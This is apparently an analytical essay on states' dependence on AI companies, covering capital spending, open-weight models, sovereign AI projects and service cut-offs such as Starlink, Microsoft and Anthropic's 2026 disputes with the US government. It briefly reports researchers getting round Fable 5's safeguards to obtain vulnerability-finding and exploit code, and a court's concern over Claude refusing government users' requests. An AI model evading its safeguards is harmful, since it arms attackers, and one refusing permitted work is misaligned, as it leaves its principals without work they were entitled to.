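Capital spending allows a better comparison, because governments invest too and the figures for both companies and governments are annual. For 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion. Plans had grown during the year. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expected America's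 biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of US GDP.

Germany's federal government planned to invest about €127 billion (roughly $150 billion) in 2026. Meta alone planned nearly as much, and the four companies together planned about five times as much.

In some ways, this comparison makes the companies look stronger relative to Germany than they are. The German figure leaves out what Germany's states and towns invest from their own revenue, while Amazon's includes warehouses. Roads and railways last for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value in a few years. Investment is also only about a quarter of the German federal budget, which pays for pensions and an army as well. And the companies have to keep investors and lenders willing to fund them, whereas a government that runs short can raise taxes. Capital spending by the five largest owners of compute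 was on course to exceed the cash from their businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Frontier AI companies can outspend a large European state on AI, but money alone does not explain why Germany has no frontier developer of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual unit for frontier work in 2026, at $3–5 billion. Germany could pay for one with a few per cent of a year's federal investment. Keeping up would be harder, because the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and most of the people who know how to train one already work for the companies.

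### What a dependent state buys

A ministry that uses a foreign AI model usually depends on several suppliers. Nobody publishes figures for how long each would take to replace, but construction times and market shares give a rough idea.

Chips are the hardest to replace. Epoch expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A country that wanted its own industry would need chip designers, factories and imported machinery, and building it would take many years even if it succeeded. But chips already in a data centre keep working when the maker stops selling new ones, so the state would have a few years to look for another supplier before its hardware became badly outdated, though it might not find one.

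Losing a cloud service has a much quicker effect, because the supplier owns the machines and can close the account. A state that had kept copies of its data and software could move to another cloud company within months. Building its own data centre would take longer. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch, but their builders have money, chip orders and experience that most ministries lack. Connecting a site to enough electricity can alone take years.

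Access to a model can end within hours, but it is often the easiest thing to replace. An official who uses a model to draft letters could switch to a rival company's model the same week. A system that screens benefit claims would need months of testing after a switch, because a different model makes different mistakes. Buying the same model through a second cloud company does not help if the developer withdraws the model, as customers discovered when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026.

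Updates also make a state dependent, but more slowly. Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that a state can start with a model under its own control and lose that control as it accepts new versions and connects the model to outside services. If it refused the updates, it would fall behind and perhaps miss security fixes. It needs staff who can test each new version before officials rely on it, and training them takes years.

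Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, also explain why money spent on one layer may achieve little. In their mathematical model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on θDC, where D and C are its capacities in data and compute, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. If θ is 0.5 and D is 0.8, raising C from 0.1 to 0.5 increases this term from 0.04 to 0.2. If C is zero, better data adds nothing to it. This is an argument for spreading the money, but it cannot forecast how much control a country would gain, because Singh and Sengupta assume the relationship and do not estimate it from evidence.

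### Open-weight models as an alternative

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. If a ministry runs a copy on its own machines, the developer cannot withdraw or alter it.

Most governments can afford the hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, about the memory of 35 H100s. Serving a whole government's staff would take many more chips, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such a system for sensitive public work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing model to a national language costs single-digit millions.

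Matching older models also takes less and less compute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which amounts to a cut of about 95 per cent over three years, before counting any improvement in chips. A determined state can therefore have last year's capabilities, which are enough for many public services. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's models, although Apertus is well below the frontier.

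Cyber defence is the most important exception, because a ministry's attackers may have the newest models. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

- On 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice. The best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, managed it on about 20.
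- On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models than the scores suggest.

The open-weight models have improved since. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above Kimi K3's 33 per cent. A ministry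 that tests its own networks by attacking them therefore got a weaker tool because of a decision in which it had no say, though many people will think Moonshot was right.

Open weights therefore protect a state from losing the model it has, but give it no right to the next one. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, or China could restrict its export. In July 2026, the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on the use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store copies of lawfully obtained weights, along with the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

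About 40 per cent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks train a model from scratch. American models make up about three-fifths of the foreign open-weight models that other projects are known to have adapted. Fourteen of the 25 projects that named a base model used Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries, including Egypt and Singapore, use Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model. A country can reduce its risk by keeping both American and Chinese models, though it will probably run them all on Nvidia's chips.

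### Who controls a "sovereign AI" project

By June 2026 CNAS had counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. It counted only projects with government backing, public money and an explicit link to national interests. More than three-fifths had a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company, so about half of all projects had a known American partner. Nvidia supplied chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, but some of those may have undisclosed foreign suppliers.

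Epoch believes that companies, not governments, own most of the infrastructure in "sovereign" AI projects. These projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centres at home and give their citizens a version of ChatGPT suited to local needs, in coordination with the American government. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's wider data-centre programme. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a very large data centre that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. G42 would have the buildings, but OpenAI kept the rights to its models, so the UAE would have no claim to ChatGPT if the partnership ended.

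A smaller Emirati project, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, is already running. CNAS lists a department of the Abu Dhabi government as its owner and Oracle as its operator, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips on infrastructure from G42. The listed budget is $3.54 billion. At the price Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters, 4,000 chips would account for only $120–200 million, so most of the money must be for other things. Ownership of the equipment depends on the contracts, so the department may not own all of it.

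Several parties could stop the service. Abu Dhabi's government could cut off the electricity or send Oracle's staff home, but it would then have to run the system itself. Oracle could stop maintaining the software, and the United States could order it to stop or refuse to license the next generation of chips. Emirati law applies to the site and everyone on it, but Oracle must also follow American law wherever it works. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls even when the data is stored abroad. The promise to keep government data in the emirate therefore gives limited protection from American authorities unless Abu Dhabi holds the only encryption keys.

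Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty (ownership and jurisdiction) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing and change it). Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells network equipment, and emphasizes cables and cooling more than most writers do, but the distinction fits Abu Dhabi well. The government there has considerable legal control and could gain more operational control by training its own engineers to run the system without Oracle.

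The UAE made its largest known concession to the United States rather than to a company. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American chips and a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Because the UAE agreed to these terms, they do not obviously breach sovereign equality, but they limit its foreign policy more than anything Oracle is known to have asked for. The American government also promotes such sales. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes how, since April 2026, companies have been able to form groups and compete for federal support to sell complete AI systems abroad.

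Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a commercial reason not to cut customers off. This protects large customers better than small ones, since losing San Marino's business would barely affect any of these companies.

### State powers that the figures leave out

Ownership of compute is a poor guide to who has to obey whom. The American government owns only a small part of the AI compute on its territory, yet it decides which countries may buy Nvidia's best chips, and the companies that own the rest must comply. A local authority can stop a data centre by refusing planning permission, even if the owner has more compute than most governments. Neither Epoch's estimates nor company accounts measure these powers.

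States can also tax, imprison and conscript people, and they can bind their successors by treaty. No amount of capital spending gives Amazon or Meta any of these powers. These companies can withhold something valuable, but industry-wide totals don't measure how much that matters to a particular government.

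## Companies and governments that cut off access, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, SpaceX, Microsoft and Anthropic have each cut off, restricted or refused a service that mattered to a government or an international body. The companies made some of these decisions themselves, and the United States, their home state, made others. In one case, Microsoft appears to have acted on its own reading of European law.

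### Starlink in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, and SpaceX turned on the service the same day. Ukrainian units soon used it to talk to one another, fly drones and direct artillery. SpaceX donated part of the equipment and service, and foreign governments and private donors paid for much of the rest, so Ukraine had few contractual rights to enforce.

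That September, Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. Musk denied it, and Isaacson corrected his account to say that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an emergency request to activate it. Musk said that activating it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions on Crimea barred the service without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it.

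A more serious allegation concerns the Kherson region later that month. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage there while Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

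If the report is right, Ukraine's army met every condition of the test for domination. SpaceX could withdraw the service at will, no other network could replace it in time, and only the American government could overrule Musk quickly. Ukraine's best remedy was to ask Washington for help. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, which made the supply more secure but gave the American government control of the contract. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised cutting off Starlink if Ukraine refused a deal on its minerals. Musk called that report false.

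### Microsoft's disconnections in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies and citizens who provided services to Khan now risked fines or prison. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

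Microsoft described the events differently. It said it had been in touch with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had never stopped serving the Court itself. This wording does not make clear who closed the official's account. Either way, the account was closed because of an American order against an official of a Netherlands-based court that 125 states had set up by treaty.

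The Court had no practical way to challenge the sanctions in the United States. Two American human rights advocates who had worked with the prosecutor's office won an injunction in Maine that July because the order restricted their freedom of speech, but that argument didn't help Khan, a British citizen working abroad. In October the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, which is developed by a company owned by the German government.

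On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that runs about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, has a 49 per cent stake in it. Four days later Microsoft blocked Nayara's access to its email, other Microsoft services and its own data, although Nayara had paid for its licences. Nayara argued that no American or Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had relied solely on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions.

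Microsoft did not publish its legal reasoning. A plausible explanation is that EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and Microsoft sells many of its services through an Irish subsidiary. India's government had said that it did not recognise such unilateral sanctions, but they still affected an Indian refinery because it used an American company's services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the service within two days and said it was talking to the EU about how to continue it.

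Microsoft's third disconnection was its own choice. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, who examined Microsoft's own business records, not the unit's files. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review supported parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions held by the Israeli defence ministry.

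Israel did not need a remedy because, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision had done no operational damage. The Palestinians in the recordings had no say at any stage, and the decision did not delete what the unit had collected.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

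American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed military users to do more than ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this arrangement broke down. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out emails and declarations from both sides.

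In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

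On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to comply. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

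Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, the official who had written the case against it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a draft contract.

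Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It sued in San Francisco over one and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the other. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war.

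In the San Francisco case, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers would test any new version before using it.

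Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and struck down the designation made under the law at issue in her case, but the other designation stayed in force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, announced that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

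A month later the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might stop working during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Limits that Anthropic had built into Claude also counted against the company, because they had more than once kept the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions on regulation.

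Lin considered whether Anthropic could sabotage a model after delivery and found that it could not. The appeals court was also concerned with what the company puts into a model beforehand. That concern is reasonable, because a model can refuse an order in the field even if its developer has no access to it. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, which weakens the concern. The concern is also weaker because the main example of refusals presented to Lin came from a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

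The Washington ruling is the latest decision, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

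Anthropic did not dominate the Pentagon under the test that fits Ukraine so well, because the Pentagon had working copies of Claude that the company could not switch off, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Hegseth still had a point about authority. A contract that forbids lawful military uses gives a company some say in how an elected government fights, and by Michael's account Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions. But governments accept restrictions in contracts all the time, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Lin agreed that it was, but held that punishing Anthropic as well was unlawful.

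### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the model had identified vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, some as old as 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

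Anthropic chose the partners, but it briefed senior officials at several agencies of its home state, the United States, before any outsider could use the model. It later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos by mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited. She found it hard to reconcile this with the government's claim that the company was a threat.

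Britain is the clearest case of a foreign government with access. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's capabilities in April, which is different from using the model to protect a country's own networks. In public statements in June, Anthropic mentioned international partners in Glasswing but named no government among them. No international rule gave other states a right to be considered for access or to know the criteria.

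If a Glasswing partner repaired a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installed the update benefited, including excluded governments such as San Marino's. But nobody would use the model to check software that only San Marino's ministries run, and excluded governments had to trust others to find and fix common flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, because publishing the model would have helped attackers too, but that doesn't explain why a company should decide which governments get access first.

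### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5 went to the public with extensive safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to block both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

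The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The order carried a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

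The legal basis for applying export controls to model access was uncertain. Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and only text crosses the border. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend the controls to access as well as to models. An 18 June letter from the congressional office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also questioned this new use of the Commerce Department's powers.

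Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

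The two sides disagree about how serious this was. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including a much smaller one of Anthropic's own, could write the same demonstration. This evidence suggests that blocking Fable 5 kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. A senior official responded in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust. Anthropic's tests help show how serious the flaw was, but they do little to address that complaint. The government also had reason to worry about undiscovered flaws, since Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually break the safeguards more thoroughly.

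The procedure is harder to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, so suing would have been slower and less certain than fixing whatever the department objected to.

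Foreign customers had even less recourse. They had not broken any rule, and the order was not addressed to them. If a customer had sued Anthropic for breach of contract, Anthropic would probably have argued that it was legally required to obey the order. The order was still in force five days later, when G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch.

A foreign government could not easily have called the directive a breach of sovereign equality either. The ban on economic coercion in the Friendly Relations Declaration did not apply, because the United States stopped a sale without asking other governments to do anything. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice did not regard even a complete trade embargo, a much more hostile measure, as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. States are generally free to decide what leaves their territory, as part of their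 own independence. Even a small state such as San Marino has this freedom, but it matters far more for a state whose companies supply the rest of the world.

### How access returned

The first relief came after two weeks, on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls still applied to everyone else and that Fable 5 remained restricted. According to Zafar, the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Anthropic described them as American organisations. The US government was now deciding who could use Mythos 5, as Anthropic had done for its most powerful model in April.

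On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms, which Lutnick set out in another letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

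In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government computing power for official tests and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It said it was still coordinating with the government on when other domestic and international partners could use Mythos 5.

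Foreign users got the models back on terms Anthropic and the US government had agreed between themselves. Some of those terms are probably good for everyone, since a stronger filter protects a Portuguese hospital as well as an American one. But a foreign ministry that had begun to rely on Fable 5 learned that the department could withdraw it again, for reasons the ministry might never hear.

Europeans reacted mainly by arguing that Europe should buy less from America. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed to secure its own AI sovereignty. Washington did have that power, but the June order did not cover Anthropic's older models or those of its rivals, so European offices could keep working with a weaker model. The people with most to lose were those who needed the newest model, such as teams searching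 for security flaws.

### Who decided

The cases fall into three types, although some of them fit awkwardly.

| Case | Type | Who decided | What the affected party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Company choice | Musk refused to extend coverage, also citing US sanctions | Ask Musk or Washington |
| Starlink in Kherson, 2022 | Company choice (SpaceX disputes the report) | Musk | Ask Musk or Washington |
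| Microsoft and the Criminal Court's prosecutor, 2025 | Home-state order | US president | Change supplier |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Mixed | Microsoft, apparently applying EU sanctions | Sue in India; service back in about a week |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Company choice | Microsoft | Move the data |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Mixed | Anthropic refused terms; the US government barred it | The Pentagon had other suppliers; Anthropic sued |
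| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Company choice | Anthropic, after briefing US agencies | Ask Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Home-state order | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the shutdown to Americans | Wait 19 days |

A company can act alone against a foreign government, even one at war. The harm depends less on the government's general strength than on whether it has an alternative to the company's service. When Israel lost a cloud service, it could store the data elsewhere, but Ukraine had no replacement for Starlink, despite having one of the largest armies in Europe. Nayara, a private firm, did better than Ukraine because it could sue Microsoft in a country whose market Microsoft wanted to keep.

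No company in these cases kept supplying a service after its home state ordered it to stop. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but obeyed it within hours, although it had earlier resisted the Pentagon's demands for months without agreeing to them. The two situations differed because an export ban only requires a company to stop, and a company that ignores it faces prosecution. To make Anthropic provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms, the government would have had to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened but did not do. A home state can therefore stop its companies from supplying a service more easily than it can dictate how they supply it, and losing the service is the main danger for a state that depends on it.

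This also complicates the idea that these companies rival states. Musk could decide where Ukraine's army had a connection, but he said he would have deferred to an American president. SpaceX or Anthropic has real power over a foreign government as long as Washington doesn't intervene, but Washington can take over that power at short notice. Writers have built quite different theories on these cases, depending on whether they start from Kherson or from 12 June.

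Eight cases are too few to show how often each type occurs, and they are not a fair sample. People notice a cut-off because something stops working and somebody complains, but compliance is much harder to notice. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the US government had asked it to, and there was no order to challenge. Outsiders know about this because Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote publicly that the process was not "optimal". The directive to Anthropic was also private. It was sent as a letter, which the government had not published when the company announced what had happened.

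Smaller cut-offs are even easier to miss. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. The public learned of the closures because he gave an interview. A company may also drop a customer, delay a release or leave a feature out of the foreign version before any official has contacted it, because its lawyers expect trouble. A ministry abroad would notice only that the product had not arrived, and could not tell whether the cause was a government's request, the company's caution or an ordinary delay.

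## Company executives in diplomacy, 2011 to 2026

Anthropic's chief executive had lunch with the G7 leaders five days after the June 2026 directive shut foreign users out of the company's newest models. Axios' *New global order* (2026) described the executives at the lunch as "treated as peers" and their companies as equivalent to nation-states.

Technology executives had been attending diplomatic meetings since 2011. To judge how far they had become peers of government leaders, it helps to separate their access to leaders, their influence on what governments write down, and their legal standing, meaning a recognised right to take part. An executive can have access without influence, for example by sitting next to a president but changing nothing in the final statement. A company can also draft most of a text without having the right to vote on it.

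### From Deauville to Seoul

In May 2011 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, invited internet executives to a two-day forum in Paris. A small delegation, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google, then went to Deauville to report to the G8 (the G7 plus Russia). *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) counts this as the first time the leaders met private business in a formal session during a summit. The executives argued against heavy regulation. Sarkozy told them that governments were the only legitimate representatives of the people's will, and the leaders' declaration praised an open internet and included the commitments on copyright and privacy that he wanted.

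In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint a technology ambassador. Its foreign minister compared the largest technology companies to new nations, and Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, opened an office in Silicon Valley. Klynge's title gave the companies no new status. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, states establish diplomatic relations with one another, so Google could not accept his credentials or expel him. Denmark, a small state, used the post to seek access to the companies. Klynge left for a job at Microsoft in 2020. Jarnecki and Mott write in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2025) that several other states have copied Denmark's idea.

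Microsoft had its own diplomatic project. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty in which governments would promise not to attack civilians' computer systems in peacetime. An independent body would investigate attacks and say which state was behind them. Smith wanted technology companies to act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland", borrowing a legal status that belongs to states. (Five years later Microsoft was helping Ukraine to defend its government's data against Russia, which was hardly neutral.)

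Microsoft's treaty proposal stalled. The company could write and publicise it, but only governments could negotiate it, and those with the strongest hacking units had little wish to. Microsoft had more success with the Paris Call of 2018, a short, non-binding declaration of principles on security in cyberspace. Some fifty governments and more than two hundred companies endorsed the same text. In 2020 Microsoft opened an office in New York to deal with the United Nations.

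Sixteen AI developers, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

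The companies strongly influenced this text, since some of them already had policies of this kind and each would set its own thresholds. They were supposed to take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but dependent states had no such role. The commitments were voluntary, and only about a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025.

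### The lunch at Evian

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the G7 summit at Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026. His office released the list of executives who would attend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026) says he personally invited Sam Altman of OpenAI. About a dozen executives came to the working lunch on the last day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of smaller firms such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that every G7 country had a company represented, as did India. Bitter takes this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

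Donald Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Altman also met separately with many of the heads of government. He, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang each posed for photographs with Macron, sitting in the chair that a visiting president or prime minister normally uses.

The lunch lasted more than two hours and was closed to the press, so accounts of it come from people who were there. The main subject was common standards for testing frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei and Hassabis wanted the United States to lead a group of countries in setting rules. Altman proposed an international forum that would agree on tests and analyse risks. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris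 Lehane, said that governments and companies were coming together around the idea of a US-led forum, and that standards could help ensure continued access to the best models.

The group did not discuss the June directive "head-on", Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). But leaders did discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Mensch was wary of American standards because whoever owns and enforces the standards can become unassailable in other countries' markets. Mistral competes with American companies, which gave him his own reasons to object, but his point still holds. After the lunch, Macron called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday reported, although he welcomed the American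 government's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous.

The leaders at the summit endorsed impartial evaluations of AI models and common methods of assessment, and asked finance officials and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI. They made no binding commitments. Macron announced a platform where democracies would define standards, with ministers to meet in September.

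The leaders' wording on evaluations is close to what Altman asked for, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it. The G7 had already backed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, the European Union was also pushing for cooperation, and officials usually settle most of a summit's texts before the leaders arrive.

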